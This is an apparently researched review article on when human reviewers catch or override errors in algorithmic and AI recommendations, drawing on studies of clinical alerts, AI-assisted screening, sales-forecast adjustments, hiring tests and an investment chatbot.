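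The group labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered either way. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

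| | Patients treated | Correct rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 50 | 70 |
| Experiment 1, "barely sensitive" | 56% | 50 | 51 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 0 | 68 |
| Experiment 2, "barely sensitive" | 37% | 0 | 47 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and rated the drug about 20 points higher for them. In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, treating those patients would have led to about six or seven more recoveries.

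The physicians' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. This small-scale version of selective labels can't be the whole explanation, though. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 11 "barely sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. Any difference in recovery between the two groups was due to chance, yet the average rating was still 47.

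Some deference to the label was reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and the instructions gave them no reason to doubt the AI. One physician's patients were also a small sample. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would often produce a 14-point gap between their recovery rates. Vinas and colleagues accept that the behaviour may partly reflect sensible trust in a system when doctors have no other knowledge. That is a fair reason to treat the two groups differently, but a poor reason to believe that a useless drug works. The label widened the gap between the groups, but it didn't cause all of that belief, since people also overestimate useless treatments without AI, especially when most patients recover anyway.

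The experiments therefore show that it is hard to learn from a stream of individual outcomes, not that feedback is useless. A table of recovery rates by label and treatment would have made the AI's fault plain, and a hospital could give its doctors one.

### Explanations that discourage checking

Another common remedy is to give reviewers a rationale for each recommendation, so that they can look for flaws in the reasoning. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In a first round of screening, 228 people made pass-or-fail decisions on 48 health equity proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

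Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective (factual) criteria, screeners followed the recommendation just as often without a rationale as with one. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendation to fail 12 percentage points more often if it included a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

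The team's conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that AI recommendations improved the quality of decisions over unaided screening, but that adding rationales did not improve it further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Screeners who read rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including some for proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers write that the narratives "suppress productive overrides", meaning overrides that would have corrected an error.

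A language model generates its rationale by the same process as its recommendation, and the rationale isn't a record of how the model reached its answer. A screener who uses the rationale to check the recommendation is consulting the same source twice. The hotline's call workers, by contrast, checked the score against records that the fault had not affected.

A recommendation counts as "wrong" here if the expert panel disagreed with it, and another panel might have decided differently on subjective criteria. The study also used only 48 proposals, so a few that GPT-4 misjudged could account for much of the effect.

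Other experiments also suggest that explanations can change how often people override an AI without helping them choose the right recommendations to override. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations somewhat increased reliance on the AI but made little difference to accuracy, however persuasive they were. Explanations can also make people override more often. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode an AI 4.5 points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of task-relevant factors, and these overrides were no more accurate.

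Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy, but did make their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right. That would help a reviewer limit her vetoes to the cases she is sure of.

### Differences between reviewers

Some people catch many more errors than others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

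| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups look almost identical when the AI is right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see no reason to prefer one over another. (Ratings have more than two categories, so some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and still chosen a wrong rating.)

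Experience does not always help. It made no detectable difference in the heart-sound trial, and expertise did not protect the proposal screeners. The kind of specialist and the task seem to matter. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists judging skin images relied on the AI less overall, and more when it was right than when it was wrong. The pilot participants' lower trust in incorrect recommendations suggests that people may sense a problem with a recommendation and still accept it.

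Organisations could test facial-recognition reviewers before hiring them. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study led by David Dobolyi, who gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared their judgements of facial similarity with those of six algorithms. People varied widely, and those with the highest scores agreed most with the algorithms. Dobolyi argues that organisations need to measure a person's ability at the task just as they measure a model's.

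But the study measured agreement with the algorithms, not how often people caught the algorithms' errors. The people with the best scores may make some of the same errors as the algorithms, because they judge faces in a similar way. To find out, an agency would have to give candidates false matches that the algorithm had produced and count how many they rejected. For comparison, only a minority of the bail judges beat the algorithm, and experience did not predict which ones.

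### What makes errors easier to catch

Independent information, which participants in the heart-sound trial lacked, is the best-supported explanation for the hotline workers' success. The information has to be separate from what the AI used. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, a researcher says that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. For example, a loan officer might see that an applicant has missed payments and treat this as a second reason to refuse, even though the model has already counted it. The researcher suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using.

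Visible signs of error help less than one might expect. The mismatched images in the heart-sound trial were a deliberate clue, but most participants didn't report that the system had become less reliable. A strange-looking image may only suggest that something is odd, whereas a history of abuse in a family's records is a reason to investigate regardless of the score.

Time probably matters, but the evidence is thin. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was important that call workers had time to inspect the records. Lane and colleagues found from mouse-tracking data that proposal screeners who clicked more on recommendations to fail a proposal on objective grounds also overrode them more often. However, people who were already sceptical may have clicked more. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked and still missed many errors. Extra time is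 unlikely to help a reviewer who has nothing else to look up.

These studies differ in task, people and type of error, so comparing them can't establish how much each condition contributes. An organisation could test its own staff by planting some wrong recommendations that a document in the file contradicts and some that nothing in the file contradicts. If reviewers caught only the first kind, better access to records would probably help more than telling them to be more vigilant.

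## What do hospital records of overridden alerts show?

Hospital prescribing software has recorded millions of overrides, so researchers can study them without planting errors. When a doctor enters a drug order, the software compares it with the patient's allergies, kidney function, age and other drugs, and displays an alert if something conflicts. The doctor then changes the order or proceeds with it, often after picking a reason from a list. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of drug interaction alerts from ten American sites. Prescribers overrode 91% of the 3.1 million alerts.

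Most of these systems use fixed rules rather than learned models. One rule, for example, suggests a different diuretic if the patient's kidneys filter blood below a certain rate. The records are therefore good evidence of how people respond to frequent, often irrelevant warnings, but weaker evidence of how they respond to modern AI.

When a doctor overrides an alert, she vetoes the software's recommendation and her own order stands. She chose that order before she saw the recommendation, so the software is checking her decision at least as much as the reverse.

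### How researchers judge an override

To judge whether overrides were right, researchers have clinicians reread a sample of patients' charts. The researchers usually report the *appropriateness rate*, which is veto precision calculated using these clinicians' judgement in place of a known answer.

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, made this their main outcome, defined as appropriate overrides divided by all overrides. They studied alerts about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys, at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011, prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts, or 78%. The researchers then proceeded as follows:

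1. Six doctors, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for an appropriate override, and revised them until they agreed on more than 90% of 50 test cases.
2. The criteria covered the patient's kidney function over the previous six months, whether the chart supported the prescriber's reason, and whether she had tried other drugs.
3. The researchers sampled 300 overrides, 200 of them from the 25 prescribers with the highest override rates.
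4. One researcher extracted the relevant facts and a physician reviewed each case. A third person helped to settle disagreements.

Researchers judged 85 of the 289 overrides they could assess (29.4%) to be appropriate. In most of these, the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was close to the alert's threshold. About 35% of overrides for repeat prescriptions were appropriate, compared with less than 5% for new prescriptions.

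The heaviest overriders rejected 95% of their alerts and the others in the sample rejected 79%, but the share of overrides judged appropriate was similar, at 28% and 32%. As with the bail judges, a high override rate did not identify the people with the worst judgement.

Two readers can agree often just because most overrides look fine to both of them. Researchers therefore report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

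$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reader calls 80% of overrides appropriate, they would agree by chance on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.69. Cho and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.93, which is very high.

A high kappa means the readers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. The doctor may have known something about the patient that she never wrote down. The study also cannot give a catch rate, because nobody checked the 899 alerts that prescribers followed.

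### Why the rates vary so widely

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and overall appropriateness from 29.4% to 100%. These are the ranges for the main types of alert, taken from the review's figures for individual studies (its abstract gives different limits for some types):

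| Alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Much of this variation comes from the alerts themselves. Duplicate-drug alerts, for example, often flag sensible orders. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where 80% of 4.4 million alerts were of this type. A doctor who wanted to give 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several duplicate alerts that took no special skill to override.

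The kidney alerts show how strongly the software affects the result. The system that Cho and colleagues studied had switched off alerts for mild kidney impairment because they were relatively unimportant. EHRIntelligence, a health technology news outlet, describes a later analysis of inpatients at Brigham and Women's, one of the same two hospitals, which examined alerts in a commercial records system. Doctors overrode every one of about 42,000 kidney alerts:

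| Alert | Alerts judged appropriate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Change the dose | 12.5% | 90.5% |
| Avoid the drug | 29.6% | 76.5% |

Doctors who override every alert aren't choosing among them, so their high appropriateness rates mainly reflect how poor the alerts were. The primary care prescribers' rate was much lower, at 29.4%, but more of their alerts probably deserved attention. The two studies may also have used different criteria, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure a difference in skill.

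The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which alerts a study samples. Alsaidan and colleagues judged 79.5% of 307 overrides appropriate, but they sampled most types of alert in roughly equal numbers. Allergy alerts, whose overrides were least often appropriate, made up about a quarter of the sample but less than 1% of all alerts. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it would raise the overall rate to about 87%. The 0% for drug interactions in Poly and colleagues' review comes from a study of an unusual subset, alerts that prescribers had dismissed as inaccurate.

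### Checking whether the alerts were relevant

An appropriateness rate is easier to interpret if someone also judges the alerts. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, did this for 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. The rule-based software displayed each alert as text beside the order, and the doctor could continue without responding. Three clinicians judged whether each alert suited the patient's condition and whether the doctor responded well:

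| | Doctor overrode | Doctor followed | Could not judge the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert irrelevant | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |
| Alert relevant | 15 | 13 | 0 | 28 |

Veto precision was 96% (340 of 355 overrides were correct), but only 7% of the alerts were relevant, so overriding at random would have been right about 93% of the time. The doctors wrongly overrode 54% of the relevant alerts, but they overrode 96% of the irrelevant ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

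The 340 right overrides outweigh the 15 wrong ones unless ignoring a relevant alert is more than about 23 times as bad as following an irrelevant one, which may well be true for some drugs.

The 7% figure does not describe prescribing alerts in general, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode and left out drug interactions. The clinicians' agreement beyond chance (kappa) was also only 0.47 for the relevance of alerts and 0.28 for the doctors' responses. The clinicians may still have agreed on about nine cases in ten, because nearly all the alerts were irrelevant and chance agreement was high. But the low kappas suggest that they often disagreed about the few relevant alerts, and the 54% is based on only 28 of those.

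Alsaidan and colleagues' readers judged that the software had displayed 80% of alerts appropriately, meaning that the alerts had followed their own rules. The Seoul result measured something different, so the two findings need not conflict. A duplicate-drug alert can follow its rule exactly and still be useless to the doctor.

Park and colleagues also found that the log had recorded many overridden alerts as followed. They sampled 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as followed. When they read the charts, they found that at least 155 of the 182 were overrides, because the doctor had dropped the order and then re-entered it within 48 hours. Studies that rely on logs alone may therefore underestimate how often doctors override alerts.

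### Whether the recorded reasons are true

Wright and colleagues give several purposes for collecting override reasons, most of which require the reason to be true. A reason can document that the doctor knew about the risk, save the pharmacist a phone call, and help the hospital find alerts that need fixing. It may also make the doctor think again, an effect that researchers have tested in a trial of antibiotic prescribing.

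The lists of reasons that prescribers choose from make the records harder to interpret. The ten American sites offered 177 different reasons in total, with between 3 and 100 on each list. Some sites used the same list for every kind of drug alert, so the options for a drug interaction alert included reasons such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". Prescribers chose a reason that had nothing to do with drug interactions in 84,911 cases, about 4% of the overrides with a reason.

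At the Saudi hospitals, doctors selected no reason for 38% of overrides. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that they overrode the alert. They typed their own entry in fewer than 1% of cases, and 68% of these entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

A sensible-looking reason may not be accurate either. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared reasons with charts at the same Boston-affiliated practices that Cho and colleagues studied. They sampled 496 overrides of serious interaction alerts from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 338 of them (68%) appropriate in an initial screening. They then checked whether the charts for those 338 supported the stated reasons. These were the most common:

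| Reason selected | Overrides checked | Supported by the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) |

Prescribers' claims about the past proved true much more often than their promises. The software let them order follow-up tests while answering the alert, but most who promised to monitor the patient did not order the test in time. However, a test at another clinic might not appear in the chart. The figure for unexplained overrides is high partly because the standard was looser, since any plausible reason in the notes counted.

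The charts showed that the intended action was taken, or supported the stated reason, in 214 of the 338 overrides judged appropriate. If only those 214 count as appropriate, the appropriateness rate falls from 68% to 43% of the 496 overrides.

A reason for overriding an alert may be true and still not justify the override. The most common reason given for overriding kidney alerts was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Cho and colleagues judged only 32% of those overrides appropriate. A patient can tolerate a drug for years and then become less able to clear it as her kidneys weaken.

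### Harm after an override

The best-known evidence on harm comes from intensive care, where patients are very ill and receive many drugs. Poly and colleagues describe a study that covered several types of alert and counted both possible and definite drug injuries. There were 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care.

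The difference suggests that the readers identified orders that were more dangerous. It doesn't establish that the overrides caused the injuries or the longer stays, because the sickest patients may both need riskier prescriptions and be more likely to suffer complications, whatever their doctors do about an alert.

Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied alerts about unusually high doses in six intensive care units. Prescribers overrode 93% of these alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. Injuries were nearly four times as common after inappropriate overrides, but the counts behind this comparison are very small:

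| | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 1,259 | 159 |
| Patient received the drug | 791 | 20 |
| Drug injuries | 10 | 1 |
| Injuries per 100 overrides where the patient received the drug | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Injuries per 100 overrides | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Wong and colleagues report that the difference between 1.3 and 5.0 is highly significant. However, if both groups had the same underlying risk, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of at least one injury among the 20 patients' orders. When calculated over all overrides, injuries were no more common after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones.

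The patient received the drug after only 13% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 63% of the appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers may have caught the dosing errors first. If so, the inappropriate overrides did little damage because other people checked the orders afterwards. The same error rate could be much more dangerous in a clinic without those checks.

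Ten of the 11 injuries followed overrides that the reviewers considered appropriate. An appropriate override can still lead to harm, because the best available drug may have serious side effects.

Known drug injuries are rare compared with the number of overridden alerts. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on an American government patient-safety site, describes an earlier intensive care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. Most of the overrides were appropriate. The researchers identified seven drug injuries, which were more likely after mistaken overrides.

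These studies look only at what happened after doctors rejected an alert. A doctor who follows an irrelevant alert may withhold a painkiller or give too little of an antibiotic, and the studies do not count the resulting harm. They therefore can't show whether patients would have been safer if doctors had followed more alerts. That would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors followed the alerts.

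### Whether the pattern extends to learned models

The alert records don't show how doctors treat warnings from machine-learning tools, such as those that predict sepsis or sudden deterioration. A paper can report an "override rate" for AI without observing any doctors. For example, *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method cut overrides of AI diagnoses from 88% to 33%. A language model diagnosed 6,689 old cardiovascular cases, and a formula counted a diagnosis as overridden if its score fell below a threshold. Part of the score measured how closely the AI's diagnosis matched the one already in the patient's record, which a doctor seeing a new patient would not have.

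Park and colleagues suggest that machine learning could make alerts more relevant by taking account of the individual patient. Veto precision would probably fall as a result, as with the software upgrade in the earlier worked example, even if doctors were as good as before at telling relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. If a new model removed 300 of the 354 irrelevant alerts in Seoul, and doctors kept overriding the same shares of relevant and irrelevant alerts, veto precision would drop from 96% to 78%.

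## Does replacing the recommendation with one's own choice improve results?

Businesses can often measure an override's effect on profit, forecast error or how long a new employee stays. Most of these overrides are substitutions, because a manager who rejects the recommended order or applicant still has to buy stock or fill the job. The results vary a lot. Overrides by merchants who sell car parts cut profit by about 6% in one experiment and raised it by about 5% in another.

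### Large and small changes to a sales forecast

At many companies, software forecasts demand from past sales, and planners can change the forecast before the company orders stock. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared both versions of more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four supply-chain companies. The planners' changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large changes tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Planners also did much better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Their upward changes more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests they were too optimistic.

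The size of an adjustment probably matters because planners want a reason before they make a large change. A planner who raises a forecast by half has probably heard about a promotion or a big new customer, while one who adds 3% may just dislike the number.

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 for each of ten products (the figures are invented). A promotion the software doesn't know about will push one of them to 130, and the other nine will sell exactly 100. The planner has heard about the promotion and raises that forecast to 120. She also moves each of the other nine by 10, up or down, on a hunch:

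| Squared error | Software alone | Planner changes all ten | Planner changes only the promoted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted product | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Nine other products | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Total | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |

Her adjustment for the promotion cuts the total error by 800, but her nine hunches add 900, so she does worse than the software. A company that looked only at the total would conclude that she knows nothing useful, and might stop her from adjusting for promotions.

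Knowing about a promotion doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *Use and misuse of information* (2016) describes experiments in which people adjusted sales forecasts for products about to go on promotion. They knew how much promotions increased sales on average, but other details about the products distracted them, and they underestimated the increase. Fildes and colleagues found the opposite error, optimism, so a company can't assume that its planners always err in the same direction. An adjustment that is too small can still beat a forecast that ignores the promotion. But if a company knows the average increase, it could build that into the software and leave the planner to adjust for whatever is unusual about a particular promotion.

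*Against Your Better Judgment?* draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies. It concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts.

### Two experiments with car-parts merchants

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history that is a poor guide to its future sales, so the tool has little useful data. The tool is at its strongest when a product has sold steadily for ten years, which makes its decisions harder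 for a merchant to improve on.

Kesavan and Kushwaha ran another experiment, with Dayton Steele, at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

The results may be opposite because merchants stepped in at different points. A merchant who expects a new brake pad to sell well can enter a higher forecast and let the algorithm calculate how much to stock. If she overrides the stocking decision instead, she has to do that calculation too. But neither experiment randomised the point of intervention, and the tools and products may also have differed, so this explanation is a guess.

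Kesavan and colleagues also set out when a change to a forecast makes it more accurate. Let *ε* be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and *η* the merchant's change. The variance of the final error is

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

Every change adds its own variance, $\sigma_\eta^2$. It pays for itself only if the changes run against the algorithm's errors strongly enough, which means that

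$$\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_\eta^2$$

For merchants' changes to improve the forecasts, the algorithm must have been, roughly, more than 5 units too low on average when a merchant raises a forecast by 10. A merchant can therefore have private information and still make the forecasts worse. At this retailer, the figures imply that the algorithm was nearly 9 units too low for every 10 units the merchants added, well above that threshold. Their changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130. They hardly altered the average forecast, so the improvement came from identifying which products' forecasts needed to change, not from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

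### What the averages leave out

The 4.92% gain was very unevenly spread. Kesavan and colleagues ranked about 17,500 products by the gross margin each had earned the year before, and divided them into ten equal groups. These are the effects on profit of letting merchants change the forecast, in standard deviations:

| Products, by last year's gross margin | Effect on profit | Statistically significant at 5%? |
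|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | +0.004 | No |
| Second | −0.006 | No |
| Third | −0.026 | Yes |
| Fourth | −0.041 | Yes |
| Fifth to seventh | −0.003 to +0.018 | No |
| Eighth | +0.071 | Yes |
| Ninth | +0.233 | Yes |
| Highest tenth | +0.495 | Yes |

The top two groups account for 97% of the net gain. The retailer could have had nearly all the benefit by asking merchants to review a fifth of its products, and slightly more than all of it by having them review the top three groups and leave the rest alone. (It would probably do a little less well than that in a later year, because these calculations pick the best groups after seeing the results.)

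Among established products, the merchants changed forecasts about as often for high-margin items (82%) as for low-margin ones (79%). They may have thought harder about the high-margin items, which would fit the researchers' view that results depend partly on motivation.

Results differed just as sharply between new and old products. Merchants cut the average squared error by about 60% for growth-stage products but barely changed it for established ones. Only 3% of the products were in the growth stage, so looking only at the typical product would have suggested that the merchants made no difference.

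Managers' overrides can also do badly on average and still improve some decisions. Choi, Forker and colleagues summarise their study of a car-parts retailer in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. A predictive model recommended which of nearly half a million parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers could override it. In the product category studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions they overrode the model when they probably should not have, and in about 10% they left the recommendation alone when they could have improved on it.

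These figures imply that managers rightly overrode the model in about 10% of all decisions, and that roughly 21% of their overrides were right (the veto precision). The model needed correcting in about 20% of cases, so overriding at random would have been right about as often. Because the figures are rounded, the managers may have done slightly better than chance. Yet Choi and colleagues found that managers' discretion improved decisions about new parts and parts with volatile demand.

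Both findings can be true if managers' overrides did a lot of damage elsewhere. Managers were only slightly more likely to override where it helped. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, roughly the difference between overriding 48% and 50% of the time.

Some of the damage came from pressure rather than poor judgement. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones, whose owners were careful with cash and suspected the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model equally often for both kinds of store, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores were downward, compared with 7% for company stores. Many of the parts they left out would probably have sold. Choi and colleagues count these as worse decisions, though a store owner who has to pay for the stock might disagree.

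Similarly, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* finds that a model usually set more profitable prices than salespeople did, but that human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. Like the model, salespeople have no history with a new client, so their advantage there may come from what they learn in conversation.

Average results can also miss rare disasters. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A reviewer could see that these prices were wrong without any private information. If no such error occurred during a trial of a few months, the results would not include the benefit of having a person there to catch one.

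### Hiring against a job test

The selective labels problem arises again in hiring, because an employer never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, whereas a merchant can see how many brake pads she sold.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied this problem at 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red using the answers that had best predicted performance among earlier workers. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

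The main outcome was how long hires stayed. This matters to these companies because the median completed job lasted 99 days and began with several weeks of paid training. The companies introduced the test at different locations at different times, which allowed a comparison of hires with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers who departed from the ratings did better. For each person a manager hired, they counted every better-rated applicant left unhired as a violation, then divided the total by the largest number possible. If ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, she passes over nine greens for the yellow, which makes nine violations. Hiring two yellows would have made 20, the maximum, so her *exception rate* is 45%. The average rate was 22%.

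The sample covered 91,000 hires by 445 managers. At the same location and with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less long. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test. The estimates imply that it lengthened employment by about 45% where exceptions were one standard deviation below average, and by only about 9% where they were one above. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its regressions are clear.)

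Declined job offers could explain some of this. The data don't include offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks as if she had overridden the test. This is less likely when there are at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held when the researchers used only those cases. At the companies that recorded output per hour, managers with more exceptions did not hire more productive people, which suggests they were not accepting shorter employment in exchange for better workers.

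To get closer to the individual decision, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. These people show what some rejected applicants would have done:

| Hired first, as an exception | Passed over, then hired later | How much longer the passed-over workers stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Green | 4% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Red | Green | about 14% |
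| Red | Yellow | about 12% |

So preferring a red applicant was usually a mistake, while preferring a yellow applicant over a green one may have done little harm. Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to the managers, because the table includes only the passed-over applicants they later hired, who were probably better than those who never got a job.

The study doesn't show what would happen if a company banned exceptions. Managers chose how often to make them, and a ban would also stop managers who have useful knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a ban might demoralise managers and that discretion may be more valuable in skilled jobs. The managers in this study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

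### Steering an investment AI and choosing from its portfolios

With a conversational AI, people can also impose their own choice by persuading the system to recommend it in the first place.

Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a May 2026 study of this question by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman. The study used records from an American investment adviser whose chatbot, built on ChatGPT models, suggested portfolios to ordinary investors. The investors could ask for whatever they liked, request changes and decide whether to buy. Between February and June 2024, 3,141 conversations produced 4,535 portfolios, of which investors bought about 10%.

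Market prices show how each of these portfolios performed, including those that nobody bought, so selective labels are not a problem. The comparison uses the *Sharpe ratio*, which is a portfolio's return minus that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the portfolio's return. A portfolio with 10% volatility that earns 5 percentage points more than a safe investment has a ratio of 0.5. If the volatility rises to 12.5% and the return stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.4.

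Steering and choosing both went with worse results:

| What the investor did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent more messages | Each additional message | Sharpe ratio 2.1% lower after two quarters |
| Named a particular stock or fund | Portfolios where the investor named none | Sharpe ratio 9.5% lower after two quarters |
| Kept revising | Last portfolio in a conversation against the first | The last consistently did worse |
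| Chose which to buy | Portfolios bought against portfolios ignored | Those bought had lower Sharpe ratios |

The first three rows show the effect of the investor's changes to the AI's recommendations, whether or not she buys them. The last row tests her choice among unchanged recommendations. In both cases the problem was higher risk without higher returns. Investors steered the AI towards fewer stocks and towards stocks that had recently risen. They were also more likely to buy when the conversation ended during market hours or when the AI's tone was more optimistic, neither of which is evidence of a portfolio's quality.

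More sophisticated investors did no worse when they named particular stocks, but sending more messages and choosing among portfolios hurt their results about as much as other investors' results.

One would expect this pattern from people who have opinions but no private information. Changing the input raised profit at the spare-parts chain, where merchants often knew something about a product that the sales data did not yet show. A retail investor who likes a stock because it went up last month is giving the AI information that the price already reflects.

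But the study did not randomly assign investors to send more or fewer messages. Those who sent more may have wanted more risk from the start, and some may have had good reasons, such as safe savings elsewhere that weren't in the data. Comparing the first and last portfolios in the same conversation rules out fixed differences between investors, but the client may still have been gradually explaining what she wanted. The Sharpe ratio penalizes extra risk unless higher returns offset it, and the results cover at most two quarters of one market. The study therefore can't show how much better the same investors would have done if they had sent fewer messages.

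*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) varied how much control people had over an AI's decisions. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips for money in groups of three, with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version, the AI recommended a move and the player could accept or revise it. In another, the player could hand the turn to the AI but could not then veto its move. Earlier groups without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Revisable advice raised that by less than one percentage point, and delegation raised it by about eight.

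The gain from delegation is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), although the abstract reports it as significant. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI, which left little time to consider its advice.

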